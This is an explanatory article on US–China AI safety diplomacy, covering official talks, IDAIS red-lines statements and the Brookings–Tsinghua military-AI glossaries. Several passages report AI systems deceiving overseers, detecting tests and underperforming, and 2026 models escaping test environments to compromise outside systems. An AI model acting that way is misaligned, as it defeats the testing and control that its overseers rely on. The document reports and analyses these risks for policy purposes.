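# Unofficial US–China dialogues on AI safety and the Geneva intergovernmental talks

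## What are Track II talks, and what were the official talks they ran beside?

The United States and China are the two leading AI powers, and their governments have talked occasionally about the technology's dangers since 2023. Officials first met to discuss them in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and their delegations did not discuss AI again until September 2026. Over the same years, scientists, scholars, former officials and company staff from the two countries kept meeting unofficially, in sessions that diplomats call Track II. Track II sessions on AI began in 2019.

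### The tracks

Track I is ordinary diplomacy, in which serving officials speak for their governments and what they agree commits those governments, at least politically. The strongest such commitment is a treaty. The AI agreements between the US and China have been much less formal, consisting of a few sentences that each government published in its own words after a meeting.

In Track II talks, no participant speaks for a government. Ruwitch (2026), in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* for NPR, described an informal network of dialogues at think tanks and universities where American and Chinese experts discuss the dangers of AI. The participants can offer advice, but their agreements bind no one. For example, the *Consensus Agreement* (2025), published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (NCUSCR), is a set of recommendations that participants in an unofficial dialogue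 on the digital economy addressed to their respective governments, although its title may suggest a treaty. One of the subjects they discussed was how to get the two governments to communicate more.

Track II participants are often former officials. When a Track II dialogue on economics held its thirtieth round in Shanghai in April 2026, a former executive vice-mayor of the city led the Chinese side and former US Trade Representative Charlene Barshefsky led the American side. The discussions were off the record, according to the Shanghai Advanced Institute of Finance's *2026 U.S.-China Track II Economic Dialogue Convened in Shanghai* (2026). Such participants can tell current officials what they hear, but cannot make promises on their behalf.

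Track 1.5 talks fall between official talks and Track II. Serving officials take part in a private capacity alongside outside experts, so they can explain their ministry's position without committing it to anything. Organisers apply the label rather loosely. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) describes an August 2026 meeting in Beijing between Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks and Americans from organisations such as the Asia Society, a non-profit. MLex's summary lists government bodies only on the Chinese side.

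### From Woodside to Geneva

The official record starts in November 2023, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco. They agreed on very little about AI. According to the White House, the two presidents accepted that AI had to be made safer and that the most advanced systems carried dangers their governments should deal with. The Geneva talks followed six months later.

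Two officials led the American delegation: Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the White House, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technologies. They brought colleagues from the White House, the State Department and the Department of Commerce. The White House had set low expectations beforehand, saying only that the two governments would exchange views on how each understood the risks and meant to address them.

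Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. The Chinese account of the meeting, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated in full, also lists representatives of the science ministry, the industry and information technology ministry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator, and the Communist Party's central office for foreign affairs.

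The two delegations issued no joint statement, and each government's own account included a complaint about the other. According to Keaten and Chan's Associated Press report, *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, a spokesperson for the US National Security Council called the discussions "candid and constructive" and said that the American envoys had raised "the misuse of AI" by China and others. In the Chinese government's English account, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the Chinese side stated its "solemn position on the U.S. restrictions and repression" in AI. This referred mainly to the export controls that keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. The Chinese delegates also argued that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI worldwide.

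The two sides agreed only that AI brings opportunities and risks, and that both governments would keep working on what the presidents had agreed at Woodside. Geopolitechs described the talks as producing very limited consensus and no material outcome.

### The nuclear statement, and the second round that never came

The presidents themselves reached the next agreement on AI. In November 2024, at their last meeting before Biden left office, they declared that humans must stay in charge of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was diplomatically unusual because neither president gave anything up. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, point out that it was not a formal agreement and that neither side made its own restraint depend on the other's. Each had concluded for its own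 reasons that a machine should not decide on nuclear use. On this reading, the diplomats negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. MacCarthy and Schonander think later understandings on AI could take the same form. This approach works only where both governments already want the same thing.

The Geneva dialogue lapsed. The Chinese foreign ministry had called it a "first meeting", but no second meeting was held before the Biden administration left office in January 2025.

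Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who also convenes Track II dialogues on AI, blames a mismatch of delegations. The Americans, writes Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, brought technical experts for a detailed conversation about the most extreme risks. The Chinese brought foreign policy experts whose motive was to get export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander tell much the same story and add that the discussion veered off into politics and trade. (They also describe the meeting as focused on military uses of AI, which neither government's statement mentions.)

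The published delegation lists only partly support this. A diplomat led the Chinese side, but four of the five other Chinese bodies deal with technology, industry or economic planning, and the two Americans in charge held policy posts, not scientific ones. The lists mostly name institutions rather than people, so they don't show who in the room understood the technology. There is better evidence that the two sides came for different purposes. Their statements afterwards show that the US wanted to talk about what people might do with AI, while China wanted to talk about who may buy the hardware.

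The mismatch is how Americans explain the problem, but Beijing's complaint also deserves some weight. Chinese officials had little reason to treat AI safety as a technical subject separate from trade while Washington was restricting the chips Chinese companies use to train their models. Singer rejects the obvious bargain of easing US chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, and notes that the idea had already failed in 2024. Without that bargain, it is unclear what a second round would have offered the Chinese side.

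### The talks resume in 2026

By the spring of 2026, the case for talking had grown stronger in both capitals. MacCarthy and Schonander date the change to 7 April, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and would not be released to the public. Anthropic shared the model with selected organisations so they could repair their systems. None of them was Chinese, and the company's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Singer puts more stress on a change inside China. In 2024, by Singer's account, only the Americans had wanted to discuss extreme risks. By spring 2026, Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, had developed its own tests for them, and an Anthropic co-founder said the results resembled Anthropic's own.

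President Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 May 2026, exactly two years after the Geneva talks. Five days later, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments again seemed to have somewhat different talks in mind. Guo spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance, while the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had described something narrower, a "protocol" on best practices to keep the models away from "nonstate actors".

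Over the summer, American experts argued about how much to ask of the new dialogue. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wanted agreements that would put some constraints on AI development in China and modest ones on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo proposed a crisis-management mechanism through which the governments would define red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and autonomous military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander thought both plans were too ambitious for the next phase. They recommended regular exchanges between technical specialists about testing and risk reduction, with no bargaining and no discussion of export controls.

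The delegations met in New York on Sunday 20 September, in a surprising setting given that advice. They discussed AI at economic and trade talks between Vice-Premier He Lifeng and, on the American side, Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's commerce ministry called it the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' mechanism for trade consultations, 秦 (2026) reported in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The foreign ministry and the State Department had led the Geneva talks, but trade negotiators led these, even though Americans usually explained Geneva's failure by saying that trade had crowded out safety. Having the same people handle trade and AI might make deals easier to strike, but it also makes it harder to keep chips off the agenda.

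Xi's state visit to Washington later that week produced the formal agreement. The governments published nearly identical texts, which can be compared in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's term for all AI, while China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text uses "AI". Under both texts, the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and the two countries will have a bilateral channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange was to take place "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

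The incident channel is the most concrete thing the two governments have agreed to on AI. Bessent had spoken of a hotline and a common view on major dangers, such as AI agents that escape control, according to the Chinese-language daily Sing Tao's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026). That goes further than the exchange of technical practice that MacCarthy and Schonander thought realistic in July, but falls short of Triolo's red lines. Two months later, public statements still did not reveal who would staff the channel, how serious an incident must be to trigger an alert, or what would happen after one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

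When a reporter asked on 28 September whether the new bilateral dialogue was enough to govern AI globally, Guo said China still regarded the United Nations as the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Yang's delegation had taken the same position at Geneva.

### The November round

It is unclear whether the November round took place as a separate meeting. On 10 November Bessent said that the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, as ChinaTechNews.com reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio sounded less hopeful the same day, telling reporters that officials had talked "at a technical level", "but we don't have anything to announce on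 it", according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). Rubio did not say when the officials had talked or who they were.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The mood was warm, but the dispute over chips had flared up again three days earlier, when the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). In Shenzhen, Xi called on the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*).

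Bessent reported one result the next day, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. If so, the understanding goes well beyond the 2024 nuclear statement, but it is hard to tell how far, because Bessent described its scope differently within the same interview. At one point he said it covered "any military decisions" that AI makes, and at another only a "major military operation". *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026) cites the interview but no joint text, and does not mention a session of the dialogue or any progress on the incident channel. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

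## What have Chinese and Western scientists agreed at the International Dialogues on AI Safety?

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings where Chinese and Western scientists discuss how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and then sign a joint statement on how to prevent one. They began in October 2023, seven months before the Geneva talks. The fifth took place in London in April 2026.

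Four computer scientists founded the series. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote a standard textbook on AI and heads the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, was the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research.

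Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk worked on the first meeting with FAR.AI, a research non-profit, and then founded the Safe AI Forum, which runs the series. The forum started as a project of FAR.AI and is now independent, as FAR.AI announced in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). It takes no money from companies' AI labs, according to the series' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, though people who work at such companies have signed some of the statements.

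Participants write each statement during the meeting. On the first day in Beijing, for example, they presented research plans and possible regulations and turned the discussion into a text. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Signing is optional. More than 20 scientists and governance experts attended the first meeting, but only some signed, according to Tsinghua AIR, Zhang's institute. The word "consensus" in the statements' titles therefore means agreement among the signatories, most of whom came because they were already worried.

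### Oxford, October 2023

The first meeting ran from 18 to 20 October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. FAR.AI organised it with CHAI and the Ditchley Foundation. Some reports give the wrong location, including *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* (Gardels, 2024), which puts the meeting at Bletchley Park, where the British government held its AI Safety Summit less than two weeks later.

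CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists 19 signatories, four of them from Chinese institutions. They wrote that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They wanted governments to register every model above a certain level of ability, including open-source copies, and wanted outside auditors to check the developers' security and the safety of their models.

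The Oxford signatories also introduced the idea of red lines, but didn't say what they should be. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down every copy immediately. That would be very hard with an open-source model, which anyone may have downloaded. The signatories also called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and on governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion.

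### The Beijing red lines

The scientists wrote the list of red lines at their second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The Safe AI Forum hosted the meeting with the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute. All four founders signed the list, as did Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who works on AI governance, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, also signed, apparently without travelling to Beijing. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, says his trip in July 2025 appears to have been his first to China. The signatories from industry included Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, but nobody from a leading American developer.

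IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five red lines:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: no system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help. Creating a new system of similar or greater ability counts as well.
- Power seeking: no system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- Assisting weapon development: no system should "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the treaties that ban biological and chemical arms.
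- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
- Deception: no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross, or is likely to cross, any of the other lines.

The ban on deception helps regulators enforce the other four bans, because they can't rely on tests of a system that can hide what it is able to do.

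To enforce the lines, the signatories wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above a set size or level of ability. A training run is the computation that produces a model, and its size is easier to observe than the finished model's abilities. Through registration, each government would know which powerful systems exist within its borders and have a way to stop dangerous ones from spreading. National regulators would then adopt common global requirements, and a country's access to world markets would depend on an international audit of its rules.

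The link to market access is the strictest proposal in the statement and the least developed. The signatories did not say who would run the audit, or who would close a market to a country that failed it. They also proposed a new trade penalty when American limits on chip sales were already one of Beijing's main complaints. Unlike those limits, the penalty would in principle apply to every country under the same standard.

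The signatories repeated the call to spend a third of AI research budgets on safety, again without defining safety research, so a company could get partway to the target by relabelling its existing work on product reliability. They also put the burden of proof on developers, which was more important for what came later. Developers would have to show that a system will not cross the red lines, and could do so with rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

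### What would a regulator have to measure?

The red line on cyberattacks looks like one of the easiest to test. A regulator could build a replica of a bank's network, cut it off from the internet, tell the model to break in, and count how often it succeeds. But the regulator would still have to make several decisions before concluding that the model had crossed the red line.

One open question is how much human help a model can get and still be acting "autonomously". Somebody has to choose the target and start the program. If that person also fixes one step where the model gets stuck, it is unclear whether the model carried out the attack by itself.

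The regulator would then have to estimate the damage a successful break-in would cause, and the statement gives no figure for how much damage is "serious". A loss that would close a small hospital might hardly matter to a large bank. American and Chinese regulators could get the same result from the same test and still disagree about whether the model had crossed the line.

The hardest question is what a model is "able" to do. A developer will want the regulator to test the product as sold, with safeguards that make it refuse to attack anyone. But if the model is free to download, users can remove those safeguards. A failed attack is also weak evidence that a model is incapable of one, since better testers might have succeeded, and some models can detect when they are being tested and may perform below their ability as a result.

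Read literally, the line also forbids the ability itself, whoever holds it. That is a problem because a model that can find flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who repair them. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from the public. It gave the model to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations for defensive work, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). On a literal reading, nobody should have built Mythos, but on a looser one, Anthropic behaved well by restricting it.

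The red line on power seeking is even vaguer. An AI agent that rents extra computers to finish a job has increased its power, and whether it did so "unduly" depends on what its user wanted. No test can settle that unless people first agree on how much is too much. Dong Ting of Tsinghua points out in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that even with good methods of checking, where to draw red lines remains partly a political decision.

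### Venice: how a developer would make its case

The third meeting, in early September 2024, was about enforcing the red lines. The Safe AI Forum held it in Venice with the Berggruen Institute, a think tank. The founders and Hinton signed again, joined by Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. This time the signatories included an employee of an American developer, Sam Bowman of Anthropic. Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu AI, also signed.

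IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) describes AI safety as something that benefits everyone, whoever pays for it. It asks states to treat safety as an area of cooperation, separate from their competition over AI's capabilities, and then makes three proposals.

Emergency preparedness would come first. Each country would set up an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents, and an international body would bring these authorities together to agree on registering models, reporting incidents and "tripwires" (warning signs that trigger a planned response). They would also draw up a global contingency plan for severe incidents. Countries could start much of this without settling how dangerous AI will become or when, which makes it the most practical of the three proposals.

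The second proposal, a safety assurance framework, sets out how a developer would show that a system stays within the Beijing red lines. Experts would first agree on early-warning thresholds, levels of ability that might mean a model is approaching a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing, but for a model above them the developer would have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the system is safe, like those engineers produce in other industries where failures kill people. Independent auditors would get enough access to the developer's staff, systems and records to check its claims. States could also require outside experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it.

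After release, developers would monitor the model's behaviour automatically, confirm that the assumptions in the safety case still held, and shut the model down safely if someone used it in conditions the case did not cover.

For the cyberattack line, a developer might set the early-warning threshold at breaking into a lightly defended test network. A model that crossed that threshold would need a safety case covering, for example, who may use the model, how the company would spot an attack in progress, and why a thief could not copy the model. This is better than a single pass-or-fail test because the regulator gets a warning before the model reaches the line, but it still does not define "serious".

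It is also unclear how strong a safety case must be, because the statement exists in two versions. The copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, requires a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. The text Gardels printed in the Berggruen Institute's magazine requires the developer to show a low probability of harm in a transparent, explainable way. The first version is stricter and may be impossible to meet at present, since the signatories wrote that the science needed to control advanced AI does not yet exist. Taken literally, it would keep the most capable models off the market until that science exists. Some participants would accept that. Russell said at the time of the Oxford meeting that developers who cannot demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems."

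The last proposal was for research on ways for a state to verify safety claims made by developers and, eventually, by other states. The signatories listed independent audits, software that keeps a tamper-resistant record of what a developer did, and mechanisms built into AI chips. The methods would have to work without exposing company secrets. Verification matters to the US and China because neither will want to hold back a powerful model based on a promise it cannot check. The funding target also differs between the two versions of the text. It is a third of AI research and development in Gardels's version, but only a "significant fraction" in AGORA's.

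### Shanghai: from prediction to evidence

The Shanghai AI Lab and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute co-hosted the fourth meeting in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. Bengio, Hinton, Yao, Xue and Fu signed its statement, as did Dan Hendrycks, an American safety researcher who advised Elon Musk's company xAI, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun.

The Shanghai meeting was about deception by AI systems. At earlier meetings the scientists had mostly written about future dangers, but in Shanghai they wrote that some existing systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI, whose chief executive also signed, read this as a sign of greater urgency but noted that much of the rest repeated earlier statements. The signatories again asked developers for safety assurances and called for more research on systems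 designed to be safe from the start.

They also changed what the red lines restrict. Most of the Beijing lines limit what a system is able to do, while the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* page describes the Shanghai lines as covering actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Actions are easier to verify than abilities, and a ban on actions would still allow models like Mythos. But a regulator may discover a forbidden action only after it has caused harm.

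### London: a warning about attackers

At the meetings from Oxford to Shanghai, the scientists worried mainly that people would lose control of AI. In London, they focused on the risk that people would use it as a weapon. Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted the London meeting, held at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026, ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos. All four founders signed the statement, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

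The full text is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories predicted that non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states "within the next year". They had in mind criminals, terrorist groups and lone individuals attacking targets such as hospitals, water supplies and power grids. They thought some damage was now likely whatever governments did, and expected biological attacks to follow more slowly.

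Their remedies were much more specific than in earlier years. Governments and developers would agree on levels of cyber ability that trigger testing and delay a model's release, and would put the agreement into a legal compact. Vetted defenders would get early access to new models so they could repair flaws before attackers found them. On the biological side, companies that make synthetic DNA would have to screen their customers' orders. The signatories singled out the US and China as having a particular responsibility to coordinate. (The official Chinese translation is not exact. The English text puts "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, and the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.)

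The London text does not use the phrase "red line" and mentions loss of control only as one of the broader risks ahead. This change of subject probably makes agreement between governments easier. The Beijing red line on cyberattacks would apply to every AI system, including those used by a country's own military hackers. The London proposals target criminals and terrorists, whom both governments already want to stop, but leave out states, which are the most capable attackers.

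### Which red lines have the AI systems of 2026 reached?

AI systems have come closest to crossing the cyberattack line, and on some readings have already crossed it. During 2026 several models broke out of badly secured test environments and compromised outside systems, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). About 400 researchers, including Bengio and Hinton, responded in October by calling for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign, and blames the incidents mainly on poor engineering. He may be right about the cause, but the models were still able to break into outside systems.

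These incidents do not confirm the London prediction, because the models belonged to developers, not poorly equipped attackers. The speed at which the technology spreads is better evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) puts freely downloadable models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If that holds for hacking, a model with the hacking abilities of the best closed models of April 2026 will become freely downloadable sometime between July 2026 and April 2027. The London deadline is therefore plausible, but the two documents are not independent, because Bengio helped write both.

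On weapons, Bengio and colleagues report that models have overtaken PhD-level experts on some tests of biological and chemical knowledge, and that users can consistently get around the safeguards. This is arguably enough to "substantially increase" someone's ability to design a weapon, though doing well on a test is not the same as making a weapon. On deception, they describe behaviour that undermines human control as a major practical problem for safety testing. Nobody has shown that a model can mislead its testers "consistently", the word used in the Beijing text.

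In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. A company that did so would not necessarily cross the Beijing line on self-improvement, which allows self-improvement that humans approve and assist. Three non-profits, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, have since gone further. In their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), they urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build better AI systems. Power seeking is the only line that is hard to assess, because there is no agreed way to measure it.

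Chinese researchers have helped turn red lines into tests. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a framework with red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers including cyberattacks, self-replication and deception. A companion report tested 18 leading models against them. Two of the lab's researchers had signed the Venice statement in 2024.

### Other exchanges among scientists

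The meetings most similar to IDAIS are two held in Singapore. More than 100 experts from eleven countries attended the first, in April 2025, according to The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems* (2025). All four IDAIS founders sat on the steering committee of the second, held on 18 and 19 May 2026. Unlike IDAIS, it was organised by Singapore's government and produced a list of research priorities, which Bengio and colleagues explicitly say is not a policy document. They argue that rival companies and countries can share most research on managing risks without losing much competitive advantage.

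The Singapore meetings attracted people who rarely sign IDAIS statements, because there was so much less to object to. The contributors in 2026 included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, all acting in a personal capacity. Staff from the British, Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes also took part, as did researchers from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank. Nobody from the US government is listed as a contributor. In 2026 the group added a new priority, preparing society to withstand misuse and failures, because the growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. The IDAIS scientists had made a similar change in London a month earlier.

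Senator Bernie Sanders convened a much smaller exchange on Capitol Hill on 29 April 2026. Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, a Chinese AI researcher, joined by video, while Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the AI researcher David Krueger attended in person, according to *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (Wong, 2026). IDAIS participants negotiate a text in private and publish it afterwards, but these four answered an American politician's questions in front of an audience. Xue, Zeng and Tegmark had already endorsed the same views by signing IDAIS statements, but this time they were speaking to the American public and Congress.

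## What have the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and other expert talks covered?

IDAIS participants have written mostly about AI that escapes control or helps criminals and terrorists. Other American and Chinese experts have focused more on how the two countries' armed forces might use AI. The best documented of their talks is the dialogue between the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. It began in October 2019, more than four years before the Geneva talks, and had reached 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

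### How the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue works

At a conference in July 2019, after a session on governing AI, people from Brookings asked Fu Ying, who chaired Tsinghua CISS, whether the two institutions could start a dialogue on AI and national security. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, gave this account at an online event in January 2025, transcribed in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Chris Meserole, who helped launch the dialogue for Brookings, said at the same event that the founders feared an arms race in which each country built up its military AI because it saw the other doing so. He said they started with two countries because norms on nuclear weapons had also begun between two powers and then spread.

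Fu led the early rounds with John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general who was then president of Brookings. Funding came from the Berggruen Institute, which later co-hosted the IDAIS meeting in Venice, and the Minderoo Foundation, a charity founded by the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief under Biden, later took over the American delegation. CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) lists Xiao first among 17 named members of the Chinese team, including two retired senior colonels who had worked at China's National Defense University. It adds that a few more members "prefer not to be identified".

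The teams met in Beijing, then in Munich, then online during the pandemic. They kept the discussions confidential until December 2020, when *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) described the first three rounds.

Meserole thought some of the most useful work was in the memos the two teams sent each other before the early rounds, including some on the ways AI systems fail. The memos showed each team that the other knew about the problems. This matters because if American planners think their Chinese counterparts don't understand how unreliable the technology is, they will expect China to rush it into service, and may take less care over safety themselves to keep up. The memos are reassuring about the experts who wrote them, but they are weaker evidence of what the officers who decide when a weapon is ready understand.

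The teams also worked through hypothetical crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war games at the Hoover Institution, began with simple scenarios, including one about AI and nuclear use, and later ran games in which Americans and Chinese played on the same team. She wrote the scenarios so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. The Chinese side sometimes supplied the scenario, and Schneider found the differences revealing because each side proposed the dangers that worried it most.

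### From four topics to a few principles

The first rounds covered four topics. Participants asked whether some targets or places should be off limits to weapons that use AI, and how human oversight and limits on force could stop an incident from escalating. They also asked whether some data should be off limits, partly because an enemy could corrupt a targeting system's training data so that it mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier. The last topic was what the two countries should do about international norms. Fu did not expect the world to agree on a total ban on AI weapons and thought it more practical to hold them to existing law.

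The Chinese team proposed grading weapons on five levels: semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated. Engineers grade self-driving cars in much the same way. Governments could then attach a rule to each level, such as requiring a person to approve every strike by a highly automated weapon.

One weapon can belong on several levels at once. A drone may fly home without help but still need an operator's permission to fire. Chinese experts later made a similar point in CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), which quotes a Chinese government paper saying that autonomy raises no humanitarian concern when it plays no part in killing, as in a reconnaissance drone. A useful scale would therefore have to grade the decision to attack separately from everything else the machine does.

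By the end of 2020 the two teams had agreed that AI weapons should comply with international law and operate under "appropriate human oversight or control". They stressed the rules of distinction (telling military targets from civilian ones) and proportionality (not causing civilian harm excessive for the military gain). By April 2024 they had also agreed that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Biden and Xi declared much the same thing seven months later.

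Apart from the nuclear one, these principles commit nobody to much. Both governments already say they follow the laws of war, and "appropriate" oversight could mean almost anything. The participants decided to write a glossary because they had noticed early on that they sometimes used words differently.

### Two glossaries, side by side

The Chinese experts proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and 25 terms were on both lists. CISS (2023) reported that in September 2023 the two sides still planned to publish a joint glossary. The five recognised nuclear powers had set a precedent in 2022 by publishing a glossary of nuclear terms, after what Xiao described as ten years of difficult discussions.

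In August 2024 they published two glossaries instead. Each team wrote its own definitions, drawing on its government's documents where it could, though neither team claims to speak for its government. Merged definitions would have had to be vague enough for both sides to accept, which would have hidden the differences the experts were trying to find. Dong Ting of Tsinghua, who worked on the project, said the point was "understanding why we define things differently" (Xu, 2025, *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*).

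"Autonomous weapons" shows why this is useful. The American definition, in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), comes from a Pentagon directive and is broad. It covers any weapon that can select and attack targets by itself once someone has activated it, even if an operator is watching and can override it. The Chinese experts follow a paper their government submitted to the United Nations in 2022, which divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has five features:

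- It carries enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes at any point in its mission.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of the conditions, the situation or the target.
- It learns from its surroundings and develops in ways that people cannot predict.

Suppose a drone circles a battlefield, finding and attacking enemy radar stations by itself, while an operator watches and can call it back. It is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, but not an unacceptable one under the Chinese definition, because the operator can stop it and it attacks only radars. If the two governments agreed to ban autonomous weapons, American officials would think they had given up the drone, while Chinese officials might think they had given up only machines that kill indiscriminately and can't be switched off. The Chinese text appears to require all five features at once,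 and few armies would want a weapon that had them all, so a ban on those terms would rule out very little. A negotiator who had read both glossaries would at least see the problem before signing.

The two teams also understand human control differently. The Chinese experts write that "meaningful human control" is not an official military term, and take it to mean that a person confirms the critical steps, such as verifying the target. The Americans borrow a stricter scholarly definition, under which the operator must make an informed, conscious decision, know enough to judge whether the attack is lawful, and be properly trained on a weapon designed and tested for effective control. A soldier who presses "confirm" every few seconds without time to look might satisfy the Chinese wording but would not meet the American definition.

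The glossary has since grown to cover the risks of AI more generally. In Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 new terms and each defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The American list now includes "loss of control" and "existential risk". It counts an event as an existential risk if it would permanently harm a fifth of the world's population. This is a low threshold, since most writers on the subject reserve the term for human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

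### Papers on military accidents

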